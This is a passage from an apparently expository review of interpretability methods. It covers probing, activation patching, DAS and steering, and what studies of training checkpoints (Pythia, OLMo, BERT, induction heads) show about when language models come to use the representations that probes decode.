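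*Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) reports a much wider gap. Llama-3.3-70B played both sides of 28 conversations about planning a research project. The characters had four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, but never stated their credentials. Okamoto and Sarti tried to decode the *partner's* level from the last-token activations just before the model took a turn. Their probe was most accurate at layer 8 of 80, at 79% (chance was 25%), and was close to chance by layer 40.

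They then took pairs of conversations that differed in one participant's expertise. At a chosen layer, they added the difference between the source's activation and the target's to the target's activation. A probe at the last layer gave the probability *p* of the source's level, from which they calculated:

effect = (*p* patched − *p* target) / (*p* source − *p* target)

The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40 onward. Random vectors of the same length produced no comparable rise.

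Llama may still use information about who it is talking to, even though the intervention at layer 8 failed. The edit changed only the last token, so attention heads in the 70 or so later layers could still read the original conversation from the earlier tokens.

The success at layer 36 is less informative than it seems. The edit added the difference between two activations to one of them, which gives the other, so it copied everything about the source conversation at that token. The later the copy, the fewer layers remain to change it, so the final state has to end up near the source's. The final probe doesn't isolate expertise either, because it sits at a depth where the partner's level is barely decodable on new data. The study shows convincingly that an edit's effect depends on its site, but it doesn't show at which layer Llama starts to use its partner's expertise. It also covers only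 one model, on conversations that the model wrote itself.

The best layer for the probe can change from one checkpoint to the next, as it did for dates in Pythia-1.4B. An intervention applied at whichever layer is best may therefore become stronger or weaker only because the layer changed.

### A direction that predicts may not be one that changes the output

Even at the right site, the probe's direction may be a poor one to push along. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, work out what the effect of a small push depends on. Pick a set of tokens that express a concept, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal, and let *q* be the total probability that the model gives them. For a small push *v*:

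change in *q* ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the push changes the logits overall. It is measured as the standard deviation of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Responsiveness is √(*q*(1 − *q*)). Alignment is the correlation, with the same weights, between whether a token belongs to the concept and the change in its logit. The formula follows from the derivative of the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities.

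Responsiveness matters a lot early in training. It is 0.5 when a model gives the concept's tokens a total probability of 0.5, but only 0.01 when that probability is 0.0001. An equally good push then changes the probability by a fiftieth as much. This is a milder form of the floor effect in the date study. Measuring the difference between two logits, as Xun did, avoids this problem, but capacity and alignment can still be low.

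To test the formula with full-sized pushes, Shafran and Geva steered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters towards 50 concepts in 16,000 passages of web text. They sorted the cases by whether capacity, responsiveness and alignment were each in the top or bottom quarter. The effect was 84% smaller when capacity was low, and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low, than when all three were high. When alignment was low, the push could make the concept *less* likely, which might be what happened at Xun's earliest checkpoints.

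Alignment also varies between contexts. Shafran and Geva calculated the best direction for the same concept in different contexts, and in early layers these directions were nearly perpendicular. Even in later layers, a direction taken from one context had at most 40% of the alignment of the best local direction in another. A single steering direction may therefore help on some prompts and hurt on others, with an average effect near zero.

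They then trained probes restricted to the 128 directions with the highest capacity, which they call causal probes. Median accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved by between 17% (Llama) and 118% (Gemma). So the concepts could be decoded from directions that affect the output, but ordinary probes had put some of their weight on other directions. A weak result from steering with an ordinary probe is therefore little evidence of whether the model uses the concept.

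An intervention sometimes fails because of how the probe was processed. Researchers often rescale an activation's coordinates to the same spread before fitting a probe, then divide each weight by its coordinate's original spread to convert the probe back. This puts large weights on coordinates that barely vary. In Jiang's Mamba-130M, the resulting direction for parity accounted for no more of the variation in activations than a random direction. Deleting it reduced performance by 0.02%, while deleting 256 directions reduced it by 89%.

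### Effects that the network doesn't produce by itself

After an intervention fails, one option is to search for a subspace that does change the output, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does. But the search may find a subspace that changes the output even though the model doesn't normally use it.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares DAS with *whole-state patching*, which copies the complete activation at one layer and token from one run into another. Whole-state patching involves no fitting, so its effect comes from the network alone. DAS copies only part of the same activation, yet in six small models it had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites.

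A two-dimensional example explains how a part can beat the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and *w* the gradient of the output. To a first approximation, copying the whole activation changes the output by *w* · Δ, while copying only the part along a direction *d* of length 1 changes it by (*w* · *d*)(*d* · Δ). Take Δ = (1, 0):

| Gradient *w* | Whole activation | Best single direction *d* | Effect along *d* | Effect along the perpendicular |
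|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (0.92, 0.38) | 1.207 | −0.207 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The two parts always add up to the whole. A search that rewards a larger effect selects the part with a positive effect and leaves out the part that counteracts it. In the bottom row, the runs differ only in the first coordinate, and the output depends only on the second. The network therefore doesn't use the difference, but the search still finds a direction with an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this kind of result as an illusion, although other researchers dispute that interpretation.

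Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the search's training objective. At the last state before the output matrix, patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. Ordinary DAS, which rewards a higher probability for the swapped answer, typically had 1.64 to 3.00 times that effect, depending on the model. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, its effect was typically within 3% of the target. Deeper inside the network, training the search to match the effect of patching the whole state at the same site also removed most of the excess, so the original objective had caused most of it.

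Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,300 sites where DAS changed the output but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when they patched the site together with another part of the sentence. Most of the DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input. Holding the attention weights fixed removed three quarters of the total DAS effect, which suggests that the learned edits often made later tokens attend to positions they would not otherwise have attended to.

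Tanyel and Ayvaz quote a remark from *CausalGym*, a 2024 benchmark by Arora and colleagues, that DAS finds causal effects even in a newly initialised model. The control on an untrained OLMo2-7B found none, but it counted only correct verbs. *CausalGym* measures changes in log-odds, which can reveal much smaller effects. A researcher who ran DAS at every checkpoint and measured log-odds could therefore wrongly conclude that the model used a representation from step 0.

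### Activations outside the normal range

An edit that creates an unnatural activation, as zeroing can, may also give a misleading positive result. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, built a tiny network to show this. It has three hidden units that output either zero or a positive number, and it assigns an input to class A if their sum is above zero. There are two kinds of A and two kinds of B. The edit adds the difference between the class averages to each B:

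| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second kind of A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both kinds of B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First kind of B, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second kind of B, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two kinds of A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The edit makes the network classify both kinds of B as A. For the first kind, though, it works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the output would think they had found how the network recognises A.

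The bottom row shows the opposite error. Grant and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from the weights they give. If a researcher replaces a B activation with the average A activation, the sum stays at zero and the intervention fails, even though the network separates the classes perfectly. Grant and colleagues note that the first edited B no longer counts as A once they move it to the nearest point between the natural A's, and they take this to confirm that the original effect was spurious. But that nearest point is the average in the bottom row, which the network wouldn't classify as A in any case. Ablation and patching often use averages, so this kind of false null could be common.

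Grant and colleagues found that DAS, mean-difference edits and sparse autoencoders (which rebuild activations from a learned dictionary of features) all measurably shift activations in real language models away from their natural distribution. They stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods, since some shifts don't affect later layers. But an edit that seems harmless on one set of prompts can change the model's answer on another, so they recommend reporting the size of the shift and testing edits in several contexts.

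### Two networks where decoding and use came apart

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, make a much stronger case for non-use. They trained three transformers to extract digits in other number bases. Given a number *N*, a base *B* and a position *D*, the answer is:

⌊*N* / *B*^*D*⌋ mod *B*

For *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 1, the answer is ⌊15.94⌋ mod 16 = 15. The networks got 99.83% of new combinations right. At the token for *D*, a linear probe decoded the quotient *N*/*B*^*D* with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.50 for a linear regression on *N*, *B* and *D* themselves. The quotient was already substantially decodable at initialisation, so the probe's result does not by itself show that the networks calculate the quotient there and use it to produce the answer.

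Darade and Thorat tested what the answer positions read from the *D* token by replacing everything those positions read from it. An attention head computes a key from each token, which helps determine how much weight the token gets, and a value, which is the information the head moves. At every layer, they replaced the *D* token's key and value with those from another prompt, but only for the answer positions. When the other prompt had a different *N* or *B*, and therefore usually a different quotient, the networks gave their original answer 100% of the time. When it had a different *D*, the networks gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time.

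This null result avoids most of the problems above. The edit replaced everything the answer positions could read from that token, so no redundant copy could survive on that route and there was no direction to choose. The networks were nearly perfect at the task, and the success with *D* shows that the edit works. Darade and Thorat conclude only that the networks don't get the quotient from the token where the probe found it, since they might still calculate one at the answer positions.

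Counting networks show the mismatch in both directions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to count up to ten shapes in an image. It splits the image into patches, each with its own token, and adds a CLS token that collects information for the final answer. They copied activations between images with different counts and trained probes on single tokens:

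| Token | Layers | Probe for the count | Effect of copying the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Weak | Changes the answer |
| Object | Final | Above 90% | None |
| CLS | Middle | About 90% | None |
| CLS | Final | Above 90% | Changes the answer |

In the middle layers, copying an object's token from an image with two objects into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2, although the same object was already there. The token evidently contained some information about the rest of the image, but not the exact count. In one image with three objects, copying a single token restored the answer only to 2. So a probe's result, whether weak or strong, doesn't show whether a token matters.

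The null results have ordinary explanations. By the final layers, the CLS token has already collected the information it uses, so little or nothing reads the object tokens. In the middle layers, attention is probably still adding information to the CLS token, which would outweigh the copy. Huang and Chang, who tested 20 pairs of images on one network, offer a similar account but call it preliminary.

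### What a study of checkpoints should report

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a probe can decode the subject's number from Pythia at step 1,000 but that the model doesn't yet use it. The researcher should first report the total effect of replacing "keys" with "key" on the verb margin. If that effect is indistinguishable from zero, the study can't test the claim at that checkpoint.

If the total effect is 0.8 logits, the next step is to copy the whole activation at the probed site. Suppose this changes the margin by 0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.04. Then copying that site alone transfers at most 5% of the total effect, whatever direction the information lies in. Reporting the interval is much more useful than reporting "not significant", which would also describe an interval from −0.5 to 0.5. The researcher should also copy the site together with other tokens in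 the same layer, in case another token provides a backup. Copying every token in a layer has to reproduce the full 0.8, which is a good check on the code.

If copying the whole activation does change the margin, the site matters, but the effect may come from something other than number. The study then has to erase number specifically and report how well a *new* probe does on the edited activations, including a nonlinear one if possible. It should compare the result with erasing random subspaces that match the original in dimension and amount of activity. If the study uses DAS, it should report the effect alongside that of whole-state patching at the same site.

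Researchers need to repeat all of this at every layer and checkpoint, fitting the directions afresh each time and scaling the pushes to the length of the activation vectors. The same procedure should also give a clear positive result at one or more later checkpoints. Otherwise, a null result at step 1,000 could just mean that the intervention never works.

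## When do attention patterns and circuits form, and does behaviour follow at once?

Researchers can also study the order of events in training by following a circuit, a set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons that together produce some behaviour. They can read its attention patterns at every checkpoint without fitting a probe, and then ablate or patch its heads. The best-known circuit contains an induction head, which helps a transformer continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

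### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A later appears again: A B … A. An induction head makes B more likely as the next token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers do this:

1. At B, a head in an earlier layer puts most of its weight on the token just before it. It adds a vector to B's residual stream that encodes "preceded by A".
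2. At the second A, the induction head computes a query, a vector that it compares with the key of every earlier token. The query encodes A, and each key encodes which token came before.
3. B's key matches the query, so the induction head puts most of its weight on B.
4. The head copies B's identity into the residual stream at the second A, and the output matrix turns this into a higher logit for B.

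An ordinary transformer needs at least two attention layers to complete the pattern A B … A with B, because an earlier layer must write "preceded by A" into B's residual stream before the induction head computes B's key. This works for any tokens A and B, so Olsson and colleagues test for it on repeated sequences of random tokens. They count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying).

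### The jump in in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th, which shows how much the extra context helps. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in models with more than one layer, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Heads with a high prefix-matching score appeared in the same window. One-layer models showed neither the jump nor these heads.

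The models' predictions also changed as one would expect from induction heads. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys" after earlier mentions of the name, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

This evidence shows only that the heads and the ability appear together. Olsson and colleagues point out that the models might be learning to combine heads across layers in general at this stage, which would make induction heads and other useful mechanisms possible at the same time. They had only 15 checkpoints for their largest models, so two changes could easily seem simultaneous.

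They therefore also changed the architecture. In a "smeared key" model, each head can mix a token's key *k*ⱼ with the key of the token before it:

*k*ⱼ ← σ(α) *k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) *k*ⱼ₋₁

Here α is a number the head learns. B's key can now contain information about A without an earlier head, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and deeper ones developed it earlier than usual. This is causal evidence that matching on the previous token matters, but the change could also help other mechanisms that use such matching.

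The most direct evidence comes from ablation. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, from the start of the jump until the end of training, so the ability depended on the heads as soon as it appeared. In small models with feed-forward layers, ablation also reduced in-context learning, but Olsson and colleagues call this only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism. They did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, where the argument rests mainly on timing and on similarity to the small models.

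The timing isn't precise enough to show a short delay in large models. At Pythia's batch size, the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would run from about step 1,190 to step 2,380, with only one public checkpoint in it, at step 2,000. Pythia's transition could come at a different point, since the timing depends on how a model is trained. For example, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that induction heads take longer to emerge when the context is longer.

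### Why an attention map isn't enough

To date the appearance of induction heads, Olsson and colleagues used the prefix-matching score, which takes no account of what a head copies. Ignoring later layers, the amount that a head adds to the logit of token *t* by attending to position *j* is:

contribution = *a*ⱼ × (*w*ₜ · *Mx*ⱼ)

Here *a*ⱼ is the attention weight, *x*ⱼ is the vector at that position, *M* is the matrix that determines what the head copies, and *w*ₜ is the token's row of the output matrix. An attention map shows only *a*ⱼ. Suppose the weight on B is 0.9. The head adds 4.5 to B's logit if the term in brackets is 5 and nothing if it is 0, but the map looks the same in both cases. The head's direct effect therefore appears only once both factors have developed.

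A head's attention pattern and its effect on the output can differ a lot, even in a fully trained model. Olsson and colleagues found a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that attends to the matching word in another language when the model translates. It scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. They suspect that later layers have to process what this head writes before it can affect the output.

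In a toy model, a head learned what to copy before it learned where to attend. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) tracks a two-layer network by testing how well its weight matrices store the associations an induction head needs. The paper calls these tests probes, but they examine weights rather than activations. The second layer's score on the copying test rose quickly, while predictions from context improved only a little. The attention map alone would not have shown this early progress. The copying associations then helped the network learn where to attend.

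An attention pattern can therefore appear before the information it moves has any effect, or only after the rest of the circuit has formed. It can also arise by chance from random weights, as most of the month-tuned heads in untrained Pythia probably did.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, intervened on an attention pattern in BERT during training. Some BERT heads attend mainly to words that are grammatically linked, such as a verb and its object. The researchers call this pattern syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they found the head that best matches each grammatical relation and counted how often the word it attends to most is the linked word. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The model is right when it gives that sentence the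 higher score, so chance accuracy is 0.5.

They dated each change by the point where a curve *f* bends upwards most sharply, which is the checkpoint *t* with the largest value of:

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

Here Δ is a fixed number of steps, such as 5,000. In all three training runs, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention rose abruptly at the start of this drop and then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP, which tests grammatical ability, turned sharply upwards later in the same drop, within roughly 10,000 steps of the rise in attention. The method finds only the sharpest bend in each curve, so BLiMP accuracy could have been rising slowly before that.

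To test whether the attention pattern causes the ability, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

loss = usual loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ discourages the pattern and a negative λ encourages it. The values are averages of three runs after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language tasks used to fine-tune each model.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
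|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Discouraged for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When Chen and colleagues discouraged syntactic attention throughout training, neither it nor BLiMP accuracy showed a clear jump. They conclude that the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability. This experiment provides much better evidence than timing alone. Ablating a finished model couldn't provide the same evidence, because it can't show what was needed for learning.

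But "necessary" is too strong, because a BLiMP score of 0.67 is still well above chance. The fall from 0.74 removes only about 29% of the above-chance accuracy. The model's loss and GLUE score also got worse, so general damage could explain some of the fall. The penalty also makes it harder for BERT to move *any* information between linked words, including their meaning. Applying the same penalty to unrelated words at similar distances would help separate these effects.

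Other results in the paper suggest a looser connection between syntactic attention and grammar. Encouraging the pattern made the loss much worse but left BLiMP at 0.74. Across random seeds, models with more syntactic attention weren't better at grammar. When Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty late enough, syntactic attention never made its usual jump, yet they describe the damage to the model's scores as limited. They acknowledge that BERT eventually finds other ways to represent some of the same information. The attention pattern probably helps BERT learn grammar at the time it does, but BERT can learn a good deal of grammar without it.

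### The agreement circuit in Pythia

In the October 2026 preprint *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues tracked how Pythia-1B and ten seeds of Pythia-410M learned to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The guard near the doctors". They counted a pair of sentences as correct only if the model chose the right verb for both the singular subject and the plural one. At step 512, every model scored below 2%. At step 2,000, Pythia-1B reached 99.0% and the 410M models had a median of 96.9%. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 94.8% and 91.7%.

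This transition happens at a similar token count to the other two. Those steps run from 1.1 to 4.2 billion tokens into Pythia's training, BERT's loss dropped between about 2.6 and 3.9 billion, and Olsson and colleagues' window was 2.5 to 5 billion. The models and training methods differ, so the match may be a coincidence. But when so much changes at about the same stage, a head and an ability appearing together is only weak evidence that one causes the other.

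Yao and colleagues therefore used interventions to determine when the heads formed. A head's necessity is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that disappears when they ablate the head. Its sufficiency is the share of the total effect that patching it alone reproduces, and its score is the lower of the two. The last column shows how many feed-forward neurons at the subject they needed to reach 50% on both measures.

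| Step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 | Subject neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5% | 48.4% | Under 2% | Not given |
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | Under 4% | 555 |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% | 83 |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% | 42 |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% | 21 |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% | 41 |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% | 31 |

In Pythia-1B, two heads in the last layer already carry most of the information about the subject's number at step 1,000. The head with the largest effect in the finished model has almost no effect until after step 2,000, and it becomes the strongest only by step 18,000. The model was already using the subject's number through other heads, so a researcher who traced only this head back through training could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model starts to use the number thousands of steps after it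 learns agreement.

Yao and colleagues tracked the heads' effects over training but not their attention maps, so the data can't show whether the layer-13 head was already attending to the subject at step 2,000, before it had much effect.

By the end of training, the layer-13 head also gets the subject's number from more than one position. Copying only what it reads from the subject reproduces 38% of the total effect, and copying only what it reads from the end of the preposition ("near") reproduces another 18%. Earlier layers have evidently passed the subject's number to the preposition.

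### How the circuit shrinks

The number of subject neurons falls from 555 to 83 between steps 2,000 and 5,000, after Pythia-1B has learned the task. It reaches a low of 21 at step 18,000 and then rises again. These counts are rough estimates because Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two and interpolated between them. A poor ranking of the neurons by importance would also inflate the count at any checkpoint, though a different version of the ranking method gave a similar trend.

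Most of the important neurons stay the same. All 21 in the group at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them remain in the final group. But their information reaches the verb mostly through head 7 in layer 15 early in training, and mostly through head 7 in layer 13 later.

For the finished model, Yao and colleagues built a circuit of 18 neurons and the layer-13 head. Ablating the whole circuit removes 78% of the preference for the correct verb. They selected some of the neurons by hand. They also left out the first feed-forward layer, which may compute whether the noun is plural, so the circuit explains how number reaches the verb better than it explains where number comes from. The circuit's sufficiency also depends on the type of sentence, dropping from 83% to 42% when an adverb comes before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often".

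A single direction found by DAS accounts for nearly all of the layer-13 head's effect. Patching this direction alone had 71% of the total effect, compared with 68% for patching the whole head and −3% for patching the rest of the head. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn about this pattern, in which a learned part has a larger effect than the whole. Here the excess is only about 5%, so the model probably does use this direction.

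The smaller models also needed fewer subject neurons as training went on. In the eight seeds without major training problems, the count fell from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end. The circuit becomes more concentrated among neurons at the subject, but usually not among attention heads. In Pythia-1B, the leading head's score rose from 49.4% to 67.1%, but in eight of the ten smaller models, the final leading head scored lower than the leading head at step 2,000. Six of the ten seeds also ended with a different leading head.

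One of the other two seeds is the clearest case of behaviour staying stable while the neurons behind it change. Its loss spiked around step 83,000. The spike didn't set back its agreement ability, but the model needed more neurons for agreement afterwards. None of the 12 important neurons from step 50,000 were among the final 30.

Yao and colleagues compare the general trend to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later switches to a general rule. They don't claim to know why the agreement circuit shrinks or changes heads.

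### The same algorithm with different heads

Changes like these needn't mean that the model has switched to a different method. Yao and colleagues report that *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed Pythia circuits for four tasks, including agreement, and found that the algorithm stayed the same over training while the circuit's components and size could change. In Pythia-1B, for instance, neurons at the subject encode its number both early and late in training, and an attention head moves that information to the position before the verb, but the head that does this changes.

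The number of attention heads involved in recalling facts grows as OLMo-7B trains. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025, peer-reviewed) tested 160 facts with prompts such as "Canada has the capital city of", at about 40 checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 200,000 and on the final model. By step 25,000, OLMo completed 80% of the location-based facts correctly. It took until step 70,000 to do as well on facts whose answer is a person's name.

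At each checkpoint, they traced the largest contributions backwards from the model's prediction and sorted heads by when they contributed. General heads are active across the whole sentence, while answer-specific heads matter only for the answers to particular facts:

| Heads | Step 5,000 | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Specific to one type of relation | 8 | 78 |
| Specific to particular answers | 11 | 99 |
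| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

The total includes a few heads for names and other entities. OLMo-7B has 1,024 heads, so the active share rises from 11% to 41%.

The increase in active heads that Hakimi and colleagues report doesn't contradict the shrinking circuit in Pythia. Ten kinds of fact may need more heads than one grammatical rule. Hakimi and colleagues also count every head whose contribution passes a threshold, whether or not the answer depends on it, and they assign roles to heads by tracing contributions rather than by ablation. The increase therefore doesn't show that more heads became necessary.

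Hakimi and colleagues also emphasise how much the answer-specific heads change. The overlap between the last intermediate checkpoint and the final model is only 0.2 (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either), so two groups of about 99 heads would share about 33. But the two checkpoints are more than 450,000 steps apart, or about 69% of training by tokens, so the heads could have changed gradually. Feed-forward layers were more stable than attention heads, which fits the finding that Pythia-1B kept most of its important neurons while its leading head changed.

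### Abilities that appear and then disappear

So far the behaviour has lasted once the model has learned it. Li and Sreedhar, in *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, a study presented at ICML 2026, found some that doesn't. They trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on simple stories. On three of their eight tests of sentence structure, accuracy peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then collapsed in all five seeds:

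| Test | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| End of sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Continuation after a modal verb | 87% | 66% |
| Adjective order | 89% | 64% |

Researchers would count all three as learned if they recorded only the first successful checkpoint, and they might miss that end-of-sentence accuracy had reached 74% earlier in training if they tested only the finished model.

In two further seeds, Li and Sreedhar compared the peak and final checkpoints by patching the residual stream. Patching in the first three layers raised end-of-sentence accuracy by 38.3 percentage points in one seed (*z* = 2.85) and 23.3 in the other (*z* = 1.83, just short of the usual threshold for significance). These increases suggest that they patched activations from the peak into the final model. If so, the later layers could still produce much of the right behaviour when given the peak activations,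 and the collapse would come mostly from a change in the early layers' output.

Ablation also identified one critical head per seed, a different one in each seed. Removing some heads helped with one kind of sentence and hurt with another, which suggests that these heads had changed function rather than deteriorated. Li and Sreedhar present the mechanism as a hypothesis because the evidence comes from two seeds of one very small model.

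In-context learning can also fade. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) distinguishes a broad form, which works even on tokens the model has barely seen in training, from a narrow form, which works only on familiar tokens. In its small transformers, the broad form disappears while the narrow one remains, so a test on familiar tokens would not detect the change. Training with "active forgetting", which repeatedly resets the token vectors, preserves the broad form.

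## Why would a representation form before the model uses it?

At step 512, a probe on Pythia-1B's final hidden state distinguishes singular from plural subjects with 97% accuracy, but the model's own choice between "is" and "are" is no better than chance. By step 2,000, the model chooses correctly on every prompt. He and colleagues, who report these figures in their October 2026 preprint, argue that the output matrix learns later than the layers below it. A gap like this could also arise because the model developed the feature to help with other predictions, because a competing solution hides the feature's effect, or because the model later learns a new use for information it already had.

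### The output matrix may learn late

He and colleagues compared probes with the model's own preferences on several kinds of agreement prompt:

| Model and prompt | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Output, step 512 | Output, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% |
| 6.9B, "The judge by the street" | 43% | 95% | 49% | 90% |
| 1B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 45% | 97% | 50% | 100% |
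| 1B, "The judge by the street" | 53% | 98% | 48% | 93% |
| 1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 56% | 100% | 22% | 55% |

Probes on the untrained model score fairly close to 50%, so most of this information appeared during training. On the first two kinds of prompt, the output had improved by step 1,000, the next public checkpoint, but it could have started improving at any point since the previous one.

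A toy case shows how a late output matrix could produce such a gap. Let the hidden state be (*z*, 1), where *z* is +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one. The output matrix turns this state into a preference for "is" over "are":

margin = *az* + *b*, with *b* = 0.5

The number *b* is a fixed preference for "is", and *a* is the weight that the output matrix puts on the subject's number. Suppose that training changes only *a*:

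| *a* | Margin, singular | Margin, plural | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 100% |

The hidden state never changes, so a probe's accuracy is always perfect. The output is right for both singular and plural subjects only once *a* exceeds 0.5, but it depends on the subject's number before that. When *a* is 0.3, changing the subject from singular to plural lowers the margin by 0.6, so the model already uses the representation, although its accuracy is still at chance.

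Pythia-1B was probably in a similar state at step 512. In the sentence pairs that Yao and colleagues tested, it got both verbs right less than 2% of the time, while independent coin flips would do so 25% of the time. A model that nearly always picks the same verb would get half the sentences right and almost none of the pairs. As in Ravulapalli and Chadha's example of a badly placed threshold, we can't tell from accuracy alone whether such a model ignores the subject's number or just gives it too little weight.

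A fixed preference can't explain the 22% accuracy on relative clauses in the bottom row of the first table, because the prompts are balanced between singular and plural subjects. Something related to number must already have influenced the output in the wrong direction. The model may have been following a simpler rule, such as making the verb agree with the nearest noun.

### Swapping output matrices between checkpoints

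If the hidden states were ready at step 512 and only the output matrix was late, a later output matrix should get the right answer from those states. He and colleagues tested this by taking the hidden state *h* from checkpoint *t* and the output matrix's rows *w* from checkpoint *s*:

margin = *h*⁽ᵗ⁾ · (*w*⁽ˢ⁾(are) − *w*⁽ˢ⁾(is))

For Pythia-6.9B at step 512, even the best output matrix from another intermediate checkpoint scored only 49%, so a late output matrix can't fully explain the gap. The hidden states also had to change, at least in the direction along which they stored the subject's number.

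The final output matrix did help at step 1,000. In Pythia-1B, it raised accuracy on the simple prompts from 80.0% to 92.5%. But training can rotate the hidden states and the output matrix together without changing any prediction, so matrices from distant checkpoints may not share the same axes. He and colleagues therefore looked for the rotation *R* that brings the final matrix as close as possible to the one from step 1,000:

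minimise ‖*W*(final) *R* − *W*(step 1,000)‖

After this rotation, accuracy fell to 56.6%, so the improvement depended on how the final matrix's axes happened to line up with the early hidden states. This weakens the result but doesn't refute it, because a rotation fitted to about 50,000 tokens could easily misplace the one direction that separates "are" from "is".

On ordinary text, the lag is large mainly for languages that were rare in Pythia's training data. On Wikipedia articles in nine languages, the step-1,000 output matrix reduced the loss of Pythia-1B's step-256 states by 1.50 nats and that of its step-512 states by 0.15 nats. English made up 2.3% of the predictions in this test, compared with about 97% of the training data. In English, the best swap reduced the loss by 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512, but the step-1,000 matrix increased the loss of the step-256 states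 by 0.73 nats.

Yao and colleagues intervened on attention heads and showed that Pythia-1B already uses the subject's number at step 1,000. A different test by He and colleagues supports this. They found eight directions that account for most of the agreement margin under the final output matrix. Removing these directions from the step-1,000 hidden states shortened the states by at most 1% but reduced accuracy under the model's own output matrix from 78.1% to 50.0%.

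### Training the output matrix faster or slower

To test the explanation during training, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data. All of them began with the same weights and saw the data in the same order. The three main runs differed only in the learning rate of the output matrix:

| Learning rate of output matrix | Median peak of its features | Gap between probe and output closes by | Final loss |
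|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the usual rate | Step 128 | Step 2,048 | 3.405 |
| Usual rate | Step 64 | Step 1,024 | 3.381 |
| Four times the usual rate | Step 32 | Step 1,024 | 3.369 |

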